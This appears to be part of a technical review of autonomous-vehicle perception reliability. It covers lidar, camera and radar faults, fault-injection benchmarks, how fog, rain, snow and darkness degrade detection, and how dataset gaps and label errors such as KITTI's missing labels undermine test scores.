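Possenti and colleagues propose grouping sensor faults by origin rather than by sensor. Hardware faults are damage, ageing or electrical malfunctions inside the sensor. Environmental faults are caused by something outside the sensor, such as dirt, bad weather or the laser pulses of another car's lidar. Calibration faults are errors in the numbers that describe a sensor's optics or position. Software faults occur in the sensor's own firmware and drivers, so a neural network's error on a good image doesn't count. Synergistic faults occur when faults of different origins act at the same time. The table gives an example of each type of fault for every sensor.

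| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Pixels stop responding: fixed dark or bright dots | Scanner wears out: fewer scans per second, narrower view | Amplifier loses gain: weaker echoes everywhere |
| Environmental | Moisture settles on the lens: blurred picture | Dirt covers part of the window: a blind patch | Dirt covers part of the housing: weak echoes in one direction |
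| Calibration | Wrong lens correction: straight lines look curved | Mount shifts: the whole point cloud turns | Antenna points slightly off axis: every echo has the wrong bearing |
| Software | Data loss: the lower half of the picture is missing | Faulty filter: no points within a band of distances | Slow processing: objects appear where they used to be |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens lets in moisture: shifting distortion | Unsteady scanner in fog: blind spots that move | Heat bends the sensor near reflective walls: ghost objects that move with temperature |

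A sensor fault's category depends on its root cause. Heat causes a hardware fault if it bends the sensor's structure and a calibration fault if it slowly changes the calibration values. A time offset between two sensors is a software fault because it comes from delays or timestamps in the firmware, although it can look like misalignment. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental faults under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults can involve both standards.

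Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit that adds these faults to recorded data. It has 94 routines, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that can vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. The toolkit corrupts consecutive frames and labels each with the fault, the affected part and the severity, so researchers can check whether a diagnostic program finds the fault and how quickly.

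The paper illustrates the faults but does not measure detector performance. Its examples show one camera image, one lidar scan and one radar scan from Boreas, a public driving dataset, before and after the researchers added severe faults. For some of the lidar and radar examples, they chose the most visible result from 100 random patterns. A few severity levels follow physical formulas, such as the 6 decibels, or three quarters of its signal power, that a radar loses when half its antenna elements are dead. Most levels are rules of thumb that nobody has calibrated against real worn sensors, so "severe" blur and "severe" misalignment have not been shown to be equally bad.

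### Loss of laser power

As a lidar's laser diode ages, it turns less of its electrical power into light. *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application*, a 2023 review from General Motors by Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, classifies this as slow degradation. A weaker pulse produces a weaker echo, and beyond a certain distance the detector can no longer separate the echo from noise.

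In clear air, the echo from an object wider than the beam is proportional to the laser power $P$ and falls with the square of the distance. The maximum range is therefore

$$R_{\max} \propto \sqrt{P}$$

A lidar whose laser has fallen to half power keeps about 71% of its original range. If it could detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 100 metres when new, it would now detect the same person at 71 metres. A car at 90 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 88 metres to stop, so it would detect the pedestrian too late. The hospital shuttle, at 18 km/h, would still have plenty of room to stop. Chang and colleagues note that a vehicle with a weakened lidar may have to slow down to stay safe.

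Vibration or temperature swings can loosen the contact between a lidar's electronics and the metal that carries their heat away. As the electronics heat up, the laser emits less light and the detector becomes noisier, so the lidar misses more real objects and reports more false ones. If the temperature keeps rising, the lidar has to shut down to avoid permanent damage.

When a lidar's laser slowly loses power, the lidar's range shrinks and the laser's voltage and current change, so a monitoring program can call for maintenance before the sensor becomes useless. A loose power connector gives no such warning, because it keeps delivering power until it breaks.

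### Camera misalignment

When a camera turns by an angle $\theta$ without the software knowing, an object at distance $d$ appears to move sideways by

$$e = d \tan\theta$$

If a camera is misaligned by half a degree, the estimated position of a pedestrian 50 metres away is off by 0.44 metres, which can place someone at the edge of the pavement in the road, or the other way round. At 10 metres the error is only 9 centimetres, so the misalignment can go unnoticed in a small garage.

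A vertical error can be worse if the software estimates distance from the camera alone. One common method is based on how far below the horizon a person's feet appear. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of someone 50 metres away appear 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts down by half a degree, the person appears higher in the picture, and the software calculates a distance of 71 metres. An upward tilt of the same size gives 39 metres.

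Vibration and heat shift a camera gradually, while a knock or a careless repair shifts it suddenly. Gradual drift is harder to notice because the system keeps working as its sensors' readings slowly become less consistent with each other. Drift can also be fast. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) mention in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that collecting the ONCE driving dataset required recalibration almost every day.

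### Time offset between sensors

If one sensor's data is late by $\Delta t$, an object that approaches at speed $v$ appears where it was earlier, with an error of

$$e = v\,\Delta t$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its camera data is 100 milliseconds late and its lidar data is on time, the two sensors' positions for a stationary pedestrian will differ by 1.4 metres. This error is the same however far away the pedestrian is, unlike the error from misalignment.

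A late camera image causes a larger position error when the shuttle is turning. When the shuttle drives round a bend with a radius of 14 metres at 5 metres per second, it turns by about 20 degrees per second, so an image that is 100 milliseconds late is 2 degrees out. This moves an object 50 metres away sideways by 1.7 metres, while the shuttle's forward motion adds only half a metre. An engineer who looked only at recordings of bends could easily mistake the late camera for a crooked one. On a straight road, the sideways error disappears if the camera is late but remains if it is crooked.

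Wear can also disrupt a lidar's timing. Chang and colleagues explain that the scanner slows down as friction builds up in it, and so falls out of sync with the other sensors. The transistors in the lidar's chips also age at different rates, so the chips drift out of step with one another and the lidar drops frames.

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit simulates time offsets by delivering an old frame. The smallest offset is one frame, which is 0.1 seconds for the camera and lidar and 0.25 seconds for the slower radar. The toolkit does not simulate smaller offsets, although even 20 milliseconds would shift a pedestrian's apparent position by 28 centimetres when seen from a car travelling at 50 km/h.

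### A cracked lens that lets in moisture

A stone hits the camera and cracks the lens. On a dry day, the crack bends and scatters light in a fixed pattern. The crack also lets in damp air, and on a cold morning water condenses inside. Light then passes through both the crack and a film of water, and the distortion changes as the film grows or dries.

A crack combined with condensation is hard to diagnose. A program that detects cracks may rely on a pattern that never changes, and one that detects condensation may rely on the picture recovering fully. Possenti and colleagues warn that detectors designed for single faults may miss combined ones, partly because the symptoms can resemble ordinary changes in the scene. It may also be unclear which team is responsible, since the crack falls under ISO 26262 and the condensation under ISO 21448.

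Chang and colleagues describe a similar chain of events inside a lidar. Years of hot and cold weather wear out the seals, moisture enters, and exposed metal corrodes. If the corrosion reaches the scanner, the lidar's view narrows and its frame rate drops. Cleaning the window would not fix this, and a dealership would have to replace the whole sensor.

It is unclear how often such combinations happen. Possenti and colleagues created theirs by pairing single faults from the literature, not by collecting cases from the road. These pairs are plausible candidates for testing, but the taxonomy gives no basis for ranking them by frequency.

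### Why silence is easier to handle than wrong data

When the power connector in the shuttle's lidar breaks, the points stop arriving. Software can detect this from the missing messages or the lidar's voltage readings. An empty point cloud is also suspicious, because the road surface normally returns some of the light. The shuttle can then ignore the lidar and slow down or stop, which is inconvenient but fairly clearly the right response. The failure becomes dangerous if the software treats missing data as a sign that there are no obstacles.

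A lidar whose mount has shifted still sends the usual number of points at the usual rate, and its voltages are normal. Chang and colleagues consider this failure difficult to detect from the lidar's own data, because the change is in its position relative to the other sensors. Fusion then combines correct camera data with misplaced lidar points. Wrong data can be much worse than missing data. In Fan and colleagues' test at Zoox, late camera images did far more damage than losing the camera altogether.

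Frozen data lies somewhere in between. It looks like a normal picture, but it has a telltale sign. In 2020, Hu, in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, deliberately caused several faults in Faster R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. To simulate missing data, Hu replaced the values with zeros, which removes all variation across the image. To simulate a freeze, Hu fed in the previous frame again. A freeze shows up in the average squared difference between consecutive frames:

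$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{MSE}(d_k - d_{k-1})$$

Here $d_k$ is the data for frame $k$. A frozen input makes $\Delta_k$ exactly zero. This is unlikely with a working camera, even in front of an empty street, because each new picture contains slightly different noise. To detect delays inside the network, Hu measured each frame's processing time. None of these checks requires knowing what is on the road.

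Hu's remaining fault occurs when the network makes a mistake on an unfamiliar image. The data flows normally and only the answer is wrong, so Hu's method compares the detections with a reference, such as the results of another sensor. If the reference is also wrong, the diagnosis will be wrong.

A disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is at fault. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) distinguish detecting a fault from identifying the faulty part. One of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the test results. If the shuttle's lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the smallest explanation is a faulty camera. If the shuttle had only a camera and a lidar, a fault in either one could explain a disagreement.

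In Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, a lidar or radar that fails silently produces empty data, but a camera that fails silently repeats the last good picture. A diagnostic program that detects silent lidar failures by looking for empty frames would miss silent camera failures.

### What injected faults do to detection

Dong and colleagues measured how faults in recorded data affect object detectors. They created 27 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, and tested 24 detectors on altered versions of three public driving datasets. Ten of the corruptions imitate sensor problems such as noise and lost lidar points, and two imitate misalignment between camera and lidar, one in space and one in time. The rest concern weather, motion and unusual objects.

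The table shows results on the nuScenes dataset for CenterPoint (lidar only), BEVFormer (cameras only) and BEVFusion (both). The score is mean average precision, which rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections, and has a maximum of 100. The score for each fault is averaged over the five severity levels.

| Fault | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
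| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Fewer lidar points | 58.6 | – | 67.8 |
| Random errors in lidar points | 45.8 | – | 60.6 |
| Lidar loses part of its field of view | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |
| Random noise in camera images | – | 15.0 | 64.4 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 68.4 |
| One sensor's data is out of date | – | – | 49.0 |

Lidar detectors still perform well when points go missing throughout the scan, because most objects keep enough points, but they perform poorly when a whole sector disappears. Even with its cameras still working, BEVFusion then scores lower than BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

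Position errors can be even more damaging. A spinning lidar measures different points at slightly different moments, so software uses the car's estimated movement to line them up. When Dong and colleagues added small random errors to that estimate, CenterPoint's score fell to 11.0 and BEVFusion's to 27.6, even though the lidar itself had worked correctly.

Spatial misalignment had very different effects on two datasets. On nuScenes, it lowered the scores of three fusion detectors by less than half a point each. On KITTI, an older dataset, it roughly halved the scores of two other fusion detectors, from 82.7 to 35.1 and from 85.9 to 43.0. Those two attach image information to individual lidar points, so a shift gives many points information about the wrong object. KITTI also counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the real one by at least 70%, while nuScenes compares the positions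 of the boxes' centres. These results don't separate the effects of these differences, but they show that no single figure can describe the harm a misaligned camera does in general.

### What injected faults do to driving

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures driving behaviour because a lower detection score doesn't show whether the vehicle would crash. Its testing framework, FADE, injects 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults into Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car software, which combines data from both sensors.

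For each fault, Tian and colleagues generated 100 simulated traffic scenarios and first ran them without the fault. They counted a safety violation only if the fault-free car had driven safely in the same scenario. Violations included collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful attempts, to search for versions of the fault that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path. They repeated the experiment ten times.

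| Fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Camera rotated | 0.6 |
| Camera shifted | 0.6 |
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera lens broken | 34.2 |
| Noise from the camera's image processor | 33.3 |
| Lidar rotated | 95.0 |
| Lidar shifted | 90.6 |
| Lidar loses laser beams | 60.8 |
| Noise from the lidar's circuits | 51.0 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to Apollo measuring distances mainly with lidar and using the camera mostly to classify objects. A misaligned lidar therefore puts obstacles in the wrong place, and the camera cannot correct the error. For traffic lights, Apollo relies on the camera because lidar can't detect their colour. When a white-balance fault gave the camera image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. A yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive on.

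A score of 95 means that the search nearly always found a harmful way to rotate the lidar, so these figures are not failure rates for real cars. Tian and colleagues also set limits on the search for each fault, and they acknowledge that these limits could affect the results. There is no common scale for judging when a rotated camera and a rotated lidar are equally bad. The researchers also count violations without rating their severity, so failing to arrive counts as much as hitting someone.

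The experiment doesn't support their suggestion that Apollo tolerates ageing lidars better than outside interference because it can gradually learn to rely on them less. Ageing takes months or years, and each test covered one short drive. Lost beams may simply do less damage than misplaced points, as in Dong and colleagues' results.

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper or scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% of the violations recurred with a partly covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with a tilted lidar and 80% with a displaced one. The simulation was therefore a reasonable guide to what the real car would do. However, they tested only cases that had already failed in simulation, so the results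 don't cover dangerous cases that the simulation missed.

The camera result may be the most useful one for the shuttle. Apollo hardly reacted to a crooked camera, but the shuttle might not be as tolerant. If it used the race car's fusion method, a crooked camera would cause it to match the pedestrian with the wrong lidar points. Its engineers would have to inject the fault into their own system to find out how well it copes. They would also have to test the radar themselves, because FADE and the benchmark by Dong and colleagues cover only cameras and lidar.

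## How much do weather and light degrade perception?

A sensor with no fault can still deliver poor data, because its signal has to cross whatever lies between the sensor and the pedestrian. In fog, that is a cloud of water droplets, each of which scatters a little light out of its path. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the share that gets through a distance $d$ falls exponentially:

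$$t = e^{-\alpha d}$$

The attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ is larger in denser fog. Weather services describe fog by its visibility $V$, the distance at which $t$ has fallen to 5%. Solving for that distance gives

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\alpha} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

Officially, fog begins when visibility drops below one kilometre, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.003 per metre. At a visibility of 100 metres, $\alpha$ is 0.03 per metre.

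### Cameras, lidar and radar in fog

Fog dims the light from an object and also adds light of its own. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the standard model of this effect, Koschmieder's law:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t)$$

Here $J$ is a pixel's brightness on a clear day, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $I$ is what the camera records. With a visibility of 100 metres, $t$ for a pedestrian 50 metres away is 22%, so the contrast between a dark coat and a pale wall behind it shrinks to 22% of its clear-day value. The contrast keeps shrinking with distance until the coat and the wall look the same grey as the fog.

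A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. The returning signal from a target at range $R$ is therefore proportional to

$$e^{-2\alpha R}$$

For the same pedestrian in the same fog, this is $e^{-3}$, so only about 5% of the clear-air signal comes back. If visibility drops to 50 metres, the figure is 0.25%. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) describes a simulated dataset that uses these two visibilities as its moderate and dense settings.

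The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, as it does in clear air. A lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 100 metres on a clear day would detect it at about 35 metres when visibility is 100 metres, and at about 24 metres when visibility is 50 metres. Either distance is enough for the hospital shuttle, which needs less than 8 metres to stop, but not for a car at 90 km/h, which needs about 88 metres.

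Droplets close to the lidar also reflect light back to it. If their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a phantom point in the fog and loses the real one. Some of this loss happens in the lidar's processing. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that keeps the whole curve of returning light, shows that the usual method of picking out peaks discards most object returns in dense fog. A better method might recover some of them, but *Fog-FWL* does not yet include detection results, and its real recordings are of artificial fog.

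Fog hardly affects radar because its droplets are far too small to scatter radar waves much. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, while Panwar and colleagues put fog droplets at 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres.

### Rain, spray, snow, dust and smoke

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets, so they do affect radar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, puts the loss in heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour at about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar, and the loss in comparable visibility at about 35 decibels per kilometre for a common type of lidar. For a target 50 metres away, a round trip of 100 metres, the radar keeps 79% of its signal and the lidar 45%. The lidar's loss is mild compared with its loss in fog. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, conclude from attenuation models that both sensors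 work well in heavy rain.

Rain also reflects radar signals, in addition to attenuating them. In tests at a weather facility with rain falling at 16 millimetres per hour, *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) recorded radar detections from the rain itself within 5 metres of the sensor. The 2021 survey notes that such echoes matter most for targets that reflect radar weakly, such as pedestrians. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes the same problem for radars at railway level crossings, where echoes from rain raise the interference that an obstacle's echo has to exceed.

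*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water on the radar's cover can bend the beam, while a layer of ice has no effect. Spray from other vehicles could cause false detections, but one test the paper cites found mostly droplets too small to reflect radar. The result probably depends on how wet the road is and on the tyres and shape of the vehicle ahead.

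Snowflakes create dense clusters of false points in lidar data, as shown in recordings reproduced in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The effect on radar depends mostly on the snow's water content, and wet snow absorbs more of the signal than dry snow. The 2021 survey estimates a loss of about 6 decibels per kilometre in heavy snowfall.

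Dust clouds scatter radar very little. Smoke, like fog, severely weakens the near-infrared light that most lidars use, but longer infrared wavelengths get through better. In a chamber filled with mist, the laboratory system in *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) still received a clear signal when only a hundred-thousandth of the near-infrared test beam got through. This physical result is promising, but the system is still far from being a lidar that could be used on a car.

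### Darkness and low sun

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness mainly affects the camera. In low light, camera images have more noise and less contrast. A low sun saturates part of the image sensor, and light scattered inside the lens washes out the surrounding image.

The size of the effect depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. A camera detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system ignores boxes that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set this threshold for YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. On BDD100K, a set of driving images, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when the threshold was chosen on clear days. On DAWN, a smaller set of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed 25.1% of objects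 in fog when one threshold was used for all weather.

Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within 20%. At night, however, this produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one and still drive. The detector had drawn boxes around many of the missed objects, but it scored those boxes too low to separate them from boxes around nothing.

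### Weather in the air and dirt on the sensor

Fog weakens the signal a little with every metre, so nearby objects remain detectable. Mud on a lidar window blocks the same directions at every distance, so it can hide somebody two metres away, and it stays there after the weather clears. Slowing down helps in fog because the vehicle can then stop within the sensor's shorter range, but it doesn't reveal a pedestrian hidden by mud, so the sensor needs cleaning.

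Tests often fail to reflect this difference. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) removed lidar points at random to imitate dense fog or heavy rain. With 90% of the points gone, the mean average precision of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, dropped to 34.1. Blocking the cameras left it at 65.7, which shows that this detector relies heavily on lidar. But random removal doesn't imitate fog or mud very well, because fog removes distant points first and adds false ones nearby, while mud removes whole sectors. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, losing a sector did far more harm than losing scattered points.

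### Detection scores in recorded weather

K-Radar is a dataset of about 35,000 frames recorded with a camera, a lidar and a radar in many kinds of weather. *RADE-Net* (2026) collects the scores of several detectors on it. The table shows four of these detectors' average precision in finding cars in three dimensions.

| Weather | Voxel-RCNN (lidar) | MixedFusion (camera and lidar) | DPFT (camera and radar) | RTNH (radar) |
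|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.8 | 84.5 | 55.7 | 49.9 |
| Overcast | 69.6 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 56.7 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 53.3 | 63.1 | 52.8 |
| Rain | 47.1 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 42.0 |
| Sleet | 46.9 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 41.5 |
| Light snow | 54.8 | 68.7 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
| Heavy snow | 37.2 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 44.5 |

The lidar detector is 32 points better than the radar detector in normal weather and slightly worse in fog, which is consistent with the physics. But the lidar detector also loses 12 points in overcast weather, even though clouds overhead cannot weaken a laser beam that travels along the road. The overcast recordings must differ from the normal ones in some other way, perhaps in the roads, the traffic or the distances to other cars. The same could be true of the fog recordings, so the lidar detector's 33-point loss there doesn't reliably measure the effect of fog.

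The weather labels also don't record how much the camera could see. *RAF* (2026) sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by how much of the image was blocked. The view was clear in 21, partly blocked in 28, and completely blocked by snow, rain or fog in 9. A detector's score for "snow" will depend on how many blocked sequences the label includes.

Simulation avoids this problem because it can show the same scene in different weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) used this approach to test camera detectors that look for small drones in flight. On average across several YOLO models, simulated snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7 points, while rain degraded detection only moderately. The share of detections that were false hardly changed in snow or fog.

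### A simulation study of weather, occlusion and time of day

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tried to find out which weather conditions affect perception most. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. The researchers combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, for a total of 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios had harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees and altered signs.

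Five camera detectors looked for the sign in every frame. Each gave a probability $p_m$ that the sign was there, and the researchers set any value below 0.20 to zero. They then calculated the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} p_m \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}(p_m-\mu)^2}$$

The models' mean confidence, $\mu$, had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how much the models disagree, and Vassilev and colleagues use it as a stand-in for uncertainty. If three models are 90% sure and two find nothing, $\mu$ is 0.54 and $\sigma$ is 0.44.

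Fog density and the height of the sun had the most influence of the five weather parameters, and dense fog at night was the worst combination. However, the heatmap illustrating this covers only YOLOv8. It seems to show how much that model's confidence varied between scenarios, rather than how much the five models disagreed.

Disagreement between the models gives no warning when all five miss the sign, because they then agree and $\sigma$ is zero. This happened in one of the few tests with a real car, at 40 km/h with a person partly hiding the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five models gave a probability of about zero, and their mean did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. Vassilev and colleagues treat a low spread with a low mean as an indication of systemic failure. But that interpretation works only when the tester knows that there is a sign. On an ordinary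 road, when all five models find nothing, there is usually no sign. The models were also trained on the same collection of photographs, COCO, so gaps in it may lead them to make the same mistakes.

The ranking also depends on CARLA's scales for fog and rain. Both are set as percentages, but 67% fog is not necessarily as severe as 67% rain. The percentages also don't translate into a visibility in metres that an engineer could write into an ODD. The researchers used the dry-road stopping distance for rain too, although their own example gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt. This makes rain look less dangerous than it would be for a real car.

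The result for the sun mostly reflects the effect of darkness, so the study provides little evidence about a low sun shining into the lens. In the first set of scenarios, the lowest sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, which is night. The second set included a test of "severe" glare on an altered sign, but the sun was again 10 degrees below the horizon, where it could not dazzle a real camera. The mean at the stopping distance in that test was about 0.40, the same as for the altered sign in bright daylight.

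Occlusion could matter more than any weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign on a clear day, the mean passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced this to between 11 and 12 metres. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't prove a general rule, but in them the ambulance caused most of the loss of range.

### Simulated weather and recorded weather

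Datasets with controlled weather severity are mostly synthetic, because researchers can choose the weather in a simulation but have to wait for it on a real road. Recorded datasets usually have only a weather label.

| Dataset | Weather | Sensors | Size | How it grades severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Recorded fog and snow | Camera, lidar, radar | About 12,000 samples, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber | No calibrated levels on the road |
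| ACDC | Recorded fog, rain, snow and night | Camera | 4,006 images with clear counterparts | Type only |
| DAWN | Recorded fog, rain, snow and sand | Camera | 1,027 images | Type only |
| K-Radar | Recorded, seven categories | Camera, lidar, radar | About 35,000 frames | Type, with light and heavy snow |
| WADS-3D | Recorded snow | Lidar | 4,100 frames | Number of snow points |
| KITTI-C | Synthetic rain, fog and strong sunlight, among others | Camera, lidar | 27 kinds of corruption | Five levels |
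| FogDrive | Synthetic fog | Camera, lidar, radar | About 133,000 frames | Visibility of 165, 100 or 50 metres |

A simulation also reflects its makers' assumptions. In FogDrive, adding radar to camera and lidar improves detection at every fog density. Part of that result follows from Panwar and colleagues' decision to leave fog effects out of the radar data, which they had good physical reasons to do, as explained above.

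The gap between simulated and recorded weather is widest for fog. Mohamed and Huang added synthetic fog to 270,000 daytime images from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and trained two detectors on them. In synthetic fog, both outperformed a detector trained on the original clear images. They lost that advantage in real fog, on 1,140 images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, where they scored 0.063 and 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clear-weather detector scored 0.065.

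All three scores are so low that fog can't be the only reason. The test images came from other roads and another camera, which may have hidden any benefit of the fog training. In the same study, people judged the study's synthetic fog more realistic than an older method's in 93% of comparisons, but detectors trained on it did no better, so fog that looks realistic may not be better for training. Training on synthetic fog before real fog did help slightly, but only after the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the network, to ten times its default.

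Developers often use synthetic weather only to find out which of several models copes best. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on synthetic corruptions with their scores on the real images in ACDC. The correlation was 0.76 overall and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificially changed brightness and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. A team that chose its network by a synthetic fog test could easily pick the wrong one. Even a high correlation shows only that the same models tend to do well in both tests, not that their scores fall by the same amount.

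Lidar detection can improve as snow gets heavier, although simulations that add flakes to the air show it getting steadily worse. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) reports that all five detectors tested on recordings from Michigan found cars more reliably in heavier snow. Recordings from Canada showed the same trend less steadily. The flakes still did harm, since filtering them out raised average precision by 6.7 points on the Michigan data, although it made almost no difference on the Canadian data. But cars in heavier snow also returned more lidar points, and this outweighed the harm.

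The likely explanation is the snow on the cars, which the simulations leave out. Snow makes the cars slightly bigger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can reflect a slanting pulse away from the sensor. Yang and Bos confirmed both effects in a separate experiment with clean and snow-covered cars.

This doesn't show that heavy snow is safe. K-Radar's results suggest the opposite, since its lidar detector scored 54.8 in light snow and 37.2 in heavy snow. Snow on the sensor or different traffic might explain the drop, but nobody has separated these causes. Yang and Bos also compared snowy scenes only with other snowy scenes, and they counted only cars. A parked car can collect a thick layer of snow, while a pedestrian crossing in front of the shuttle carries very little, so falling snow may well matter more for detecting the pedestrian than the car.

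## How does a dataset become a point of failure?

A camera detector learns what pedestrians look like from labelled images, and its developers then test it on other labelled images. In many projects, the same vehicles recorded both sets in the same places, and the same people labelled them. If both sets have the same flaw, the detector can learn it in training and the test may not reveal it.

Abrecht and colleagues trace dataset failures to an assumption behind ordinary test scores. A score predicts performance on the road only if the training and test images are independent samples of the conditions the vehicle will meet. In practice, developers choose where and when to record, annotators make mistakes, and the world changes after the recording ends.

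### Rare classes and missing situations

Suppose the shuttle's test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs. A detector that finds 95% of the people on foot and none of the wheelchair users has a recall of 94.8%. If it found wheelchair users as reliably as everyone else, its recall would be 95.0%, a difference of 0.2 points that few engineers would investigate.

The same arithmetic applies during training, which adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard losses give every example the same weight. Twenty wheelchair users among 10,000 pedestrians therefore have little influence on what the network learns. The most common loss for classification also doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so it penalizes mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck.

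Developers can collect more examples of a rare group or give them more weight, although this may change performance on other groups. They can also report a separate score for each group, but only if the test set has enough examples of each.

An engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues asked how to tell whether a dataset has enough variety of children as well as enough children. Five hundred images could show only five children, with a hundred frames of each. Another interviewee had difficulty finding frames with animals in them, even though the operational design domain (ODD) required such data.

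### Missing and misplaced labels

An unlabelled person in a training image trains the network to treat similar examples as background. An unlabelled person in a test image distorts the score, because detecting them counts as a false detection and missing them carries no penalty.

Both effects probably occur in KITTI, a driving dataset that researchers have used since 2012. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) rechecked its pedestrian labels and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. A larger follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026), covered seven classes in KITTI and three other datasets. Crowd workers marked every object they could see and drew a box around each, and at least 11 people judged each object's class. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348.

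Testing against the new labels lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, from 74.7 to 26.7. It raised the score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that recognises objects from text descriptions, from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of models as largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first.

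KITTI's creators knowingly left some of the missing third of objects unlabelled. They marked some regions containing such objects as "don't care", and the new count includes those regions. Most of the additions are also small or ambiguous. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original total, compared with 57.4% under the looser criteria.

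Whether small objects matter depends on the vehicle's stopping distance. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.75 metres tall is 40 pixels high at about 32 metres. The shuttle needs less than 8 metres to stop and could tolerate poor labels beyond that distance. A car at 90 km/h needs about 88 metres to stop, and at that distance the same person is 14 pixels high and more likely to lack a label.

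Label errors can also cluster in the conditions where perception is already weakest. One person interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues suspected that annotators label people less accurately on rainy nights than in daylight. Another reported confusion over which lane a vehicle is in while it changes lanes. Two annotators can follow the same instructions and produce different labels, and the network is then trained on both.

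Label errors can also arise without an annotator. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) examines road labels that come from a map. If the recording car's estimated position or heading is wrong, the labels are wrong too, even if the map is accurate. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) found that wrong class labels and badly placed boxes did similar damage to a detector trained on KITTI.

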